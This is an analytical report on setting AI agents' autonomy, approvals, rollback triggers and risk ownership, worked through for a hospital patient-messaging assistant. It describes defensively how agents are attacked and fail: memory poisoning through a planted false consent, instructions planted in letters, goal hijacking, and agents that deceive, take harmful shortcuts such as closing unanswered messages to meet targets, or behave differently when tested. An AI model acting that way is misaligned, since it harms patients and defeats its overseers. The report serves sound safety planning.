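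For each action that needs approval, the hospital has to choose an approver with both the authority and the knowledge to refuse. The levels don't determine who that should be. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, so at level 4 a patient who writes to the assistant would approve the consequential actions herself. This makes sense for moving her own appointment, since she knows which day suits her. It doesn't work for a change of dose, which requires clinical knowledge, or for releasing a full record, because the person writing may be impersonating the patient to steal it.

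*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* also leaves open how an agent can reliably know when to ask for approval. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, from six agencies, says that designers or operators should decide when an action needs approval and never leave this to the agent.

Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may work. Each certificate would cover one combination of model, instructions, tools and setting, and the developer would have to renew it if any of these changed. A hospital can apply the same idea without a certifier by recording the exact version for which it granted each permission.

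### Least agency

Before choosing an approver, the hospital should ask whether the task needs an agent at all. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) has a principle called "least agency", which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes as giving agents only the autonomy that a safe, bounded task requires. This goes further than least privilege, because an agent with narrow access can still have too much freedom in how it uses that access.

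For appointment reminders, for example, an ordinary program can send each patient a fixed text the day before the visit. A model that decides whom to remind, when and in what words adds risk and probably little benefit. The six agencies similarly advise organisations to consider other solutions for repetitive work, including dropping low-value processes.

*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) lists ten risks alongside the principle, with real incidents for most of them. EchoLeak is its example of a hijacked goal. The other risks are misused tools, abused identities and privileges, supply-chain weaknesses, unexpected code execution, poisoned memory, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, misplaced human trust, and rogue agents.

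The list helps a hospital find risks it has overlooked, such as poisoned memory. A thief using a patient's account might write, "I've agreed that my sister can receive my results." If the assistant stores this as a fact, it may send a result to the sister's address weeks later, when the message is no longer in the context. The hospital should treat the assistant's memory as untrusted content when deciding what the assistant may do without approval.

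The list doesn't show how much autonomy a particular task needs. A hospital can find out by giving the assistant none at first and adding only what it turns out to need.

### The six agencies' guidance

The guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies published on 1 May 2026 is the most cautious of these documents. It sorts the risks into five groups:

| Group | What goes wrong | In the hospital |
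|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than it needs, or an attacker steals its identity | A thief uses the assistant's key to read records |
| Design and configuration | The set-up is insecure, for example because systems are poorly separated | An intruder gets from a scheduling add-on into the billing system |
| Behaviour | The agent misreads its goal, takes a harmful shortcut, deceives people or obeys an attacker | The assistant closes unanswered messages to meet a target |
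| Structural | Errors spread through connected agents and tools | One agent invents a missing allergy entry, and another uses it in a reply |
| Accountability | Nobody can establish what caused a result | A wrong dose appears, and the logs of three suppliers don't show where it came from |

The last two groups are a reason to judge the whole system as well as each action. Mistakes by a seemingly harmless agent, such as one that only looks up allergies, matter more if another agent acts on them without checking.

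The phased launch that the agencies recommend should start with clearly defined, low-risk tasks. The hospital assistant might first draft replies about appointments, then send them itself for one clinic, and later for all clinics. The hospital should avoid adding a new tool and removing an approval step at the same time, because it would be harder to tell which change caused a problem.

Approval requirements should become stricter as the stakes rise. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest that several AI agents approve moderate-stakes actions, and that a person also approve high-stakes ones. Extra agents add less protection if they run on the same model or rely on the same forged letter. The agencies also want software to restrict an agent's permissions automatically when it behaves unexpectedly, and to prevent it from changing its own privileges.

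The guidance also tells organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data. It advises using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, yet it also includes instructions for approving high-stakes actions, possibly because an agent approved for simple work can drift into more dangerous work. The agencies specifically want human control to prevent this.

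### Companies that give agents sensitive work

Some companies already go further than the agencies advise. IMDA describes three of them:

- At Bank of Singapore, a private bank, agents read clients' tax submissions and property documents and draft a memo on where their wealth came from. Staff check the extracted figures and approve the final memo.
- The drug company MSD uses agents in work on clinical trial protocols and other clinical documents. It has five levels of agency with stricter review at the higher ones, and by default it keeps suppliers' agents inside their own platforms.
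- Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll, including the bank transfer.

Terminal 3's arrangement is the most autonomous of the three. Instead of approving each step, the human resources director issues a digital authorisation before each run. It lists the employee records the agent may use, the rates and expense limits, and the maximum total payment. Salaries and bank details stay inside protected hardware, which does the calculations and blocks anything outside the authorisation. The agent receives only reference numbers and general reasons for any problem.

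A hospital could use the same method for flu vaccinations. A clinician would approve the wording, the patient list and the maximum number of messages, and the assistant would then send the invitations and book the appointments.

The agencies' best argument is that nobody can yet show these systems fail rarely enough. They point out that evaluation methods, security tools and standards are immature, and that agents may behave differently when tested. With medical data, a failure can also be permanent, and it harms patients who had no say in the decision.

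The companies' best argument is that an organisation can limit what an agent does without being able to predict it. For example, Terminal 3's agent can't leak a salary it never received. Avoiding agents also carries risks. If a hospital's nurses are already behind with their messages, some patients wait too long for an answer, and tired staff make mistakes. A fair assessment would compare the agent with the hospital's current service.

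OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) also supports the companies' position, in that it is a guide to deploying autonomous agents. But it warns that a valid credential doesn't by itself establish which actions are authorised, and the agencies would surely agree.

The companies' accounts are weak evidence of safety, because none of the three reports how often the agent makes a mistake, and Terminal 3 sells the kind of privacy technology it describes. They do show that sensitive data and dangerous actions are separate matters, though the agencies' short piece of advice does not distinguish them. Bank of Singapore's agents, for example, read very sensitive documents but can only produce a draft.

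These examples support letting a hospital's assistant draft from records and perhaps send routine messages within limits a person has set. They do not support letting it give clinical advice alone, because none of the three companies describes an agent making a comparable judgement without review.

### How experienced users supervise an agent

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how people supervise an agent differently as they get used to it. The company analysed millions of interactions with Claude Code and with its public API, which other companies use to connect their own products.

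Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among users with about 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with about 5% for users with around ten sessions.

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent. New users approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The company concludes that regulators should look at whether people can monitor the agent and intervene, and shouldn't require approval of every action. Anthropic sells agents and so benefits from that conclusion, but the tests of human approval also support it.

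Claude Code also stopped on its own to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic notes that Claude Code may not be stopping at the right moments.

The study can't show whether experienced users are safer, because it didn't measure how much harm either group allowed. More interruptions don't necessarily mean people catch more dangerous actions. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, and another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more intervention. People who reached 750 sessions had chosen to keep using the product, so they may have trusted it more from the start.

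The method also suits programming better than medicine, because programmers can easily test and undo the work. A nurse monitoring replies to patients can interrupt only after a patient has received a wrong one, unless the software holds each reply for a few minutes.

In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million tool calls through its public interface, 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, 73% seemed to involve a person in some way, and only 0.8% seemed irreversible. Claude made these classifications and sometimes labelled calls as involving a person when they didn't. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, and Anthropic counts an email to a customer as irreversible, so the irreversible share would be far higher for an assistant whose main job is to answer patients.

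The sample also included agents that retrieve patients' medical records. Claude rated this group 4.4 out of 10 for risk, among the highest in the study, and 3.2 for autonomy. Some organisations therefore seem to be using agents with medical records already, under fairly close direction, although Anthropic can't tell real use from tests.

### When to raise autonomy

A hospital should remove an approval step for one action at a time, and only if it can answer yes to all of these questions:

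- Does software limit the worst result to something the hospital could accept?
- Has the assistant done this action with approval for long enough to give a useful estimate of its error rate?
- Did the reviewers catch the errors that the hospital planted during that time? If they didn't, a low rate of refusals may only mean that nobody was reading.
- Would the hospital quickly notice a wrong action and be able to repair the damage?
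- Are the model, instructions, tools and data sources still the ones it tested?

The hospital also has to weigh the staff time saved by dropping an approval against the expected harm. A long approval queue is a good reason to examine whether an action needs approval, but it doesn't make the action safer.

An organisation can still review what a model does after it stops requiring approval. Dayos still audits the requests that its agent resolves without an engineer. The hospital could have a nurse read a random sample of the replies that went out without approval, with a larger sample just after each change.

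### When to lower it

Lowering autonomy should be faster than raising it. Software can automatically restore the approval step when the assistant opens a planted record, tries to reach an unknown address or suddenly handles far more records than usual. The step should also return when a supplier changes the model, and stay in place until the hospital has repeated its tests. A person then decides whether to remove it again.

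If the hospital knows the cause of a failure, it may need to restrict only one action. But if the assistant sent a letter to the wrong patient because two patients shared a name, every action that looks up patients by name has the same weakness. Until the hospital knows the cause, it should restrict everything that uses the same tool or data.

Requiring approval again helps only if someone has time to review properly. If the assistant has been sending 3,000 replies a day without approval, a ward can't suddenly review them all. The hospital should then stop the assistant from sending replies and return to its previous procedure, so staff have to stay in practice at it.

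### Who owns the risk

Each permission needs an owner, a named person who accepts the remaining risk and can withdraw the permission. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to define legal accountability and risk ownership in their policies. IMDA suggests dividing the work among leaders, product teams, security teams and users. In its example, the professional services firm PwC Singapore did this for a system that drafts internal reports. One person is responsible for making sure the use is appropriate and has enough human oversight. Other teams assess the risks and maintain the software, and specialists check each draft.

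In a hospital, the head of outpatient services could be responsible for the assistant's permission to move appointments, and the chief pharmacist for any permission that concerns doses. The IT department can run the assistant, but it isn't in a position to judge how much clinical risk is acceptable. The supplier can't be responsible for these permissions either, because it doesn't answer to the hospital's patients.

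The owner needs the authority to switch off the action without asking a committee, and a deputy who can do so at night. The nurse who approves individual requests shouldn't be the owner, because she has perhaps half a minute for each one and no control over how many she receives. Holding her responsible for every mistake she misses gives the hospital an excuse to leave a badly designed system in place.

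### When to refuse a use altogether

Some uses should not go ahead even with approval. The clearest case is an action that could have an unacceptable result that neither software nor a reviewer could reliably prevent. An assistant that rewrites medication lists from patients' messages is probably one example, because a false claim about a dose can look normal and a busy clinician may approve it.

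The hospital should also refuse if a supplier won't explain where data goes or provide logs of what its agent did. In such cases, IMDA recommends looking for another product, building one, or narrowing the use so that the agent can't reach sensitive data. If no one with enough authority will take responsibility for the risk, the hospital should treat that as a sign that the people who understand the work consider it too dangerous.

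An organisation can reconsider a refusal later. Dayos plans to do this for some of its excluded tasks as safeguards improve and are shown to work in real use. The hospital should record why it refused the use and what evidence would justify allowing it, so that a later manager doesn't allow it merely because the supplier has released a new version.

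## What does the decision look like for a hospital assistant?

Suppose an English hospital is about to introduce an assistant for patients' messages. The permissions and costs in this example are illustrative, but several of the limits come from existing NHS guidance.

### Six actions

The hospital sets permissions for each action separately, as the frameworks on autonomy recommend.

| Action | Data access | Hard limits | Approver | Record kept | Way to undo it |
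|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an appointment | The verified patient's bookings, no clinical notes | Read-only; software puts the date into a fixed sentence in the patient's portal | Nobody | Request, booking shown, time | Send a correction |
| Summarise a record for its clinician | Whatever that clinician may open for this patient | No tools for sending or editing; each statement links to its source | The clinician, before relying on it | Summary, versions of the documents used | Delete it, though a decision based on it may stand |
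| Draft a reply | The message, and relevant fields that both patient and clinician may read | Saves to a folder that no program sends from | The clinician who sends it | Draft, final text, sender | Discard it before sending |
| Send a routine reminder | Date, time, place, contact preference | Fixed template; one per booking; address from the contact record | Head of outpatient services and a clinical safety officer, once per template | Template, address, time sent | Send a correction |
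| Send test results | One result for one verified patient | Fixed release rules for each type of test; portal only; weekdays only | Nobody for routine tests, otherwise the clinician who ordered the test | Result number, rule or clinician, time opened | Withdraw it, if the patient hasn't read it |
| Change a prescription | Medication list, allergies, the patient's request | The assistant can't edit the list or issue a prescription | The prescriber, who enters the change herself | Request, decision, reason | Cancel it before a pharmacy downloads it |

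Only some of this work needs a language model. The model works out what a patient is asking, summarises records and drafts replies. Ordinary programs send the reminders and release the results, so a planted instruction can't change what they send or where it goes.

Even an appointment reminder can reveal something private. NHS England's *Texting, emailing and messaging patients and service users* gives the example of a message that only confirms a 10.30 appointment, when the visit is for a hepatitis B vaccine after a sexual assault. A relative who handles the patient's messages may then ask unwelcome questions. The hospital therefore asks patients how they want to be contacted. Its clinical safety officer confirms that a message containing personal information suits its channel, as advised in HTN's *NHS Transformation Directorate launches best practice and content guidance for patient messaging*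 (2026).

The hospital copies its rules for releasing test results from NHS England's *Clinical guidance for automation of results release in patient engagement portals*. Patients see most quantitative results immediately. The portal may hold results from scans, tissue samples and tumour markers for up to 28 days, which leaves time to discuss a possible diagnosis with the patient. It never releases genetic test results automatically, and it releases no laboratory or scan results at weekends, when patients may be unable to reach anyone. Delayed results do eventually appear, because withholding them can also be unsafe. A patient who can see a result is a "backstop" if the hospital has overlooked it.

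Prescriptions get the strictest rule because staff have so little time to correct a mistake. According to Community Pharmacy England's *Cancellation and Not Dispensed (ND) in EPS* (2013, updated August 2026), a prescriber can cancel an electronic prescription only until a pharmacy downloads it. A prescriber who gets no confirmation within five minutes should assume the cancellation failed. Once the patient has the medicine, BNSSG ICB, the NHS body for the Bristol area, advises that somebody has to contact them. If the assistant could issue prescriptions, a patient might take a wrong dose before anyone at the hospital noticed.

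### One message on a Saturday

On Saturday evening, a patient asks through the portal when her next appointment is and whether her blood count is back. She adds that her ankles have been swollen since she started new blood-pressure tablets.

The software has verified the patient's login and limits every search to her record. The model identifies three requests in her message. For the appointment, the software looks up the booking and inserts the date into a prewritten sentence. For the blood count, it applies the rules for releasing results and tells her that results appear on weekdays. Because the third request mentions a symptom, the software passes the whole message to the nurse on call and tells the patient that a person will answer. The nurse phones her, asks about breathlessness and chest pain, and decides that the tablets can wait until Monday.

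On Monday, the patient's doctor asks the assistant to summarise the record since the new tablets began. The links help her spot an invented statement but not an omission. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, which covers software that writes up consultations, lists missing critical information among the clinical hazards, so she also checks the medication list herself. She then edits the assistant's draft reply, sends it, issues a prescription for different tablets and books a check-up. A program sends a reminder the day before the appointment.

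Instructions planted in a letter could still distort the summary or the draft and mislead the doctor, but they couldn't make the assistant send anything or change the prescription.

### When a review is worth its cost

The hospital could have designed the release of results less carefully. Suppose the assistant could send a file with up to 100 patients' results to another clinic, and a nurse had to approve each file. Whether her review is worth its cost depends on six quantities:

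- *p*: the chance that an action is harmful
- *d*: the chance that the review blocks a harmful action
- *L*: the loss if a harmful action goes through
- *c*: the cost of one review
- *f*: the chance that the review blocks a harmless action
- *B*: the cost of a wrongly blocked action

Without a review, the expected loss per action is *pL*. With one, the hospital always pays *c*, still loses *L* when the reviewer misses a harmful action, and loses *B* when she blocks a harmless one. The expected total is *c* + *p*(1 − *d*)*L* + (1 − *p*)*fB*. The review is worthwhile if this total is lower than *pL*, which simplifies to:

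*p·d·L* > *c* + (1 − *p*)·*f·B*

Suppose one file in 10,000 goes to the wrong place, and the hospital then spends £2,000 on investigation, notification and compensation for each of the 100 patients, so *L* is £200,000. For *d*, the hospital uses 13.6%, the share of paid testers who blocked a dangerous command in Anthropic's experiment. Each review takes a minute of a nurse's time, which costs £0.50 at £30 an hour. The reviewer wrongly blocks 3% of harmless files, and each mistaken block takes up ten minutes of somebody's time, which costs £5.

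The left side is then 0.0001 × 0.136 × £200,000 = £2.72. The right side is £0.50 + 0.9999 × 0.03 × £5, or about £0.65. The review prevents about four times as much loss as it costs, so it is worth having.

But the nurse still misses most of the harmful files. The remaining expected loss is *p*(1 − *d*)*L*, or £17.28 per file and £17,280 over 1,000 files. Over those 1,000 files, the hospital would have about a 92% chance of losing nothing and an 8% chance of losing £200,000 or more, so a year without a loss would be little evidence that the risk is low.

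To decide whether to allow the action at all, the hospital has to compare its full expected cost, £17.93 per file including review, with what the assistant saves. If a nurse could prepare and send the file herself in five minutes, the assistant saves £2.50. Even if review is worthwhile, the hospital should then refuse this use unless nurses would misdirect such files nearly as often.

If *L* were £2,000, the same review would cost £0.65 and prevent less than £0.03 of loss, so the hospital would do better without it. With *p* at one in 10,000, the review pays for itself once *L* reaches about £48,000.

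A review may fail the test because it is too weak or too expensive, not because the action is safe without it. For example, if a doctor spent £7.50 worth of time on each file and caught only 13.6% of the harmful ones, the review would cost more than the £2.72 of expected loss it prevented. But without the review, the expected loss would be £20 per file. The hospital would need a tighter limit or a better reviewer, or it should refuse the use.

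### A better reviewer or a smaller loss

The table changes one or two numbers at a time and keeps the others as they were.

| Case | Loss prevented per action | Cost of review per action | Expected loss left per 1,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | £2.72 | £0.65 | £17,280 |
| Tired reviewer, *d* = 5% | £1.00 | £0.65 | £19,000 |
| Better reviewer, *d* = 89% | £17.80 | £0.65 | £2,200 |
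| Hard limit, *L* = £2,000, with the original review | £0.03 | £0.65 | £173 |
| Hard limit, *L* = £2,000, no review | None | None | £200 |

The 5% for testers late in a session and the 89% for the automated check also come from Anthropic's experiment. Review by the tired reviewer would still just pay for itself, but it would remove only a twentieth of the danger. A reviewer as good as the automated check would reduce the remaining loss from £17,280 to £2,200.

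A hard limit of one patient's result per action works even better, without a reviewer. It reduces the expected loss to £200 per 1,000 actions, far less than the assistant saves. The hospital's design therefore allows only one result for one verified patient.

The limit does not prevent repeated mistakes, which the formula leaves out. If the software confuses two lists of patients, it can make the same mistake in 100 separate actions and still cause the whole £200,000 loss. The hospital therefore also needs a cap on how many results go out in an hour, and a rule that stops all releases after the first confirmed mistake.

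### How reliable are the numbers?

The chance of harm, *p*, is rarely known. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* summarises a study by Tse and colleagues that provides one of the few relevant estimates. GPT-4, now an old model, drafted answers to messages from teenage patients and the adults who manage their accounts. In fewer than 1% of cases, it disclosed confidential information that nobody had asked for. When an adult had written the message, it recognised this only 76% of the time.

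"Fewer than 1%" could mean one in 200 or one in 10,000, and the decision depends on which it is. If *p* were 1%, the action with the hard limit would have an expected loss of £20, the same as the original action without a limit. The 13.6% review would then be worth its cost again and would leave an expected loss of about £17, as before. A hospital that doesn't know *p* should use the highest value its tests haven't ruled out.

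Detection rates from programming may not transfer to medicine either. The doctors in Biro and colleagues' simulation caught about a third of the faulty drafts, but reviewers can do much better when errors are common and they know what the text should say. *For the record*, a review of voice technology for clinical notes, reports that human editing cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, a reduction of about 88%. It also warns that omissions are especially hard to notice.

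A review of free text costs far more than £0.50. In the simulations that *For the record* covers, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft note, which would cost £2.25 even at £30 an hour. Replies to patients may be shorter, but they also need editing. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study of 146,000 portal conversations at a rural health system, in which researchers compared AI drafts with real responses. According to Shryock's *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one*, the drafts often ran too long, skipped follow-up questions and included inaccurate details that doctors had to catch. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that staff in live pilots used few drafts and had to edit nearly all of them. The hospital should therefore time its own staff before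 assuming that AI drafts save them work.

The cost of wrongly blocking an action varies even more. An estimate of £5 is reasonable for a delayed reminder, but blocking a reply about chest pain could lead to a patient's death.

Even perfect estimates wouldn't settle the decision, because some obligations don't depend on the hospital's costs. The hospital has to meet its data protection duties whether or not doing so saves money. A patient who wants a person to answer should be able to get one, even if the assistant would probably have given the same reply. The formula also counts only the total loss, so small savings on thousands of patients could outweigh a serious harm to one patient who didn't agree to that exchange.

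### Utah's pilots

The US state of Utah is testing how to give medical AI more autonomy in stages, using prescription renewals, which the English hospital reserves for people. Under an agreement that the company Doctronic signed in October 2025, its AI may eventually renew prescriptions without a doctor's approval. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement* (2026), the AI may renew only drugs on a fixed list of about 190, and it may not start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. Doctors review the first 250 patients' renewals before the pharmacy receives them, the next 1,000 patients' renewals afterwards, and then 5–10% each month.

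The state has since made the first step stricter. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that each group of drugs now needs its own 250 prescriptions before it can advance, so a good record with blood-pressure tablets doesn't count towards antidepressants.

A later agreement with another company, Legion, covers psychiatric drugs. Under it, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires the AI to agree with doctors on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000.

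Doctronic's early results would not have met those conditions. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that doctors agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended in the first five months. The figure was 97% when it included cases where a second doctor overruled the first one's doubts. After seven months, each renewal still needed a doctor's approval. In an update about three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* says that nobody had reported a serious safety incident, though outside testers had found possible vulnerabilities to deliberate attacks.

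In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the programme's immediate suspension. It argued that patients who keep renewing a drug without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. An agreement rate may not reflect this harm, because it measures whether decisions match on the day, not what happens to the patient afterwards.

Agreement rates are also a poor measure of rare mistakes. Even if none of 1,250 reviewed renewals had been harmful, the true rate of harmful renewals could be as high as about 0.24%, which is 24 times the one in 10,000 in the formula. The agreement rate also goes up if doctors accept the AI's suggestions too readily, so a hospital that uses it needs to plant errors and check whether doctors catch them.

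### From drafting to sending

The English hospital starts by using the assistant in one clinic, only for practical questions about a booked visit, such as where to go and what to bring. For these replies, the assistant can read only the booking and the clinic's public information. A serious error is a reply that gives unsafe advice, includes another patient's data or misses a symptom. The numbers are again illustrative.

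| Stage | What happens to a reply | Who checks it | Conditions for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Draft | Staff send it | Staff, before sending | At least three months and 1,000 drafts; no serious errors; wrong facts in fewer than 1%; staff caught at least 24 of 30 planted errors |
| 2. Send with a delay | Software holds it for ten minutes, then sends it, in office hours only | Staff, on the same day | 3,000 replies; no serious errors; wrong facts in fewer than 0.5%; a successful rehearsal of the emergency stop |
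| 3. Send | Software sends it at once, at any hour | Staff check a random 10% and every complaint | The hospital may start another clinic or kind of message at stage 1 |

The planted errors help the hospital estimate how many real errors staff missed. If staff found nine wrong facts in 1,000 drafts and caught 80% of the planted errors, the drafts probably contained about 11 wrong facts. If they caught only 13.6% of the planted errors, the drafts may have contained about 66.

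Even after 3,000 replies without a serious error, an error rate of 0.1% is still possible. That rate hardly matters for replies that send someone to the wrong entrance, but if a missed symptom costs £200,000, the expected loss could be as high as £200 per message. A nurse therefore still reads every incoming message on the day it arrives, at all three stages. Reading a message takes perhaps half a minute, or £0.25 of her time, and the assistant still saves her from writing the reply.

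The owner of the permission signs off on each move to a new stage. If a condition hasn't been met, the move doesn't happen, however long the current stage has lasted. Utah's pilots have the same rule.

### Moving back

In some of Utah's pilots, a severe adverse event, a data breach or a critical system failure sends every decision back to human review, and the company must tell the state within 24 hours. The hospital uses similar triggers, and software applies them wherever it can. The assistant returns to stage 1 if:

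- a reply contains a serious error, even if nobody was harmed
- the assistant opens a planted record or tries to reach an address outside the portal
- the supplier reports a breach
- the model, instructions, tools or data sources change
- wrong facts appear in more than 1% of a month's sample
- nobody is available to read the incoming messages

Other clinics or kinds of message go back as well if the cause might affect them. At stage 3, the hospital also lets the assistant send only as many replies as staff could take over the next morning. At three minutes each, 100 replies would take them five hours.

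After a serious error or a change of model, the hospital restarts its count of replies from zero, because the earlier replies came from a system that had an undetected fault or no longer exists. If the only problem was that no nurse was available to read the messages, the hospital can keep the count and resume when a nurse is back.
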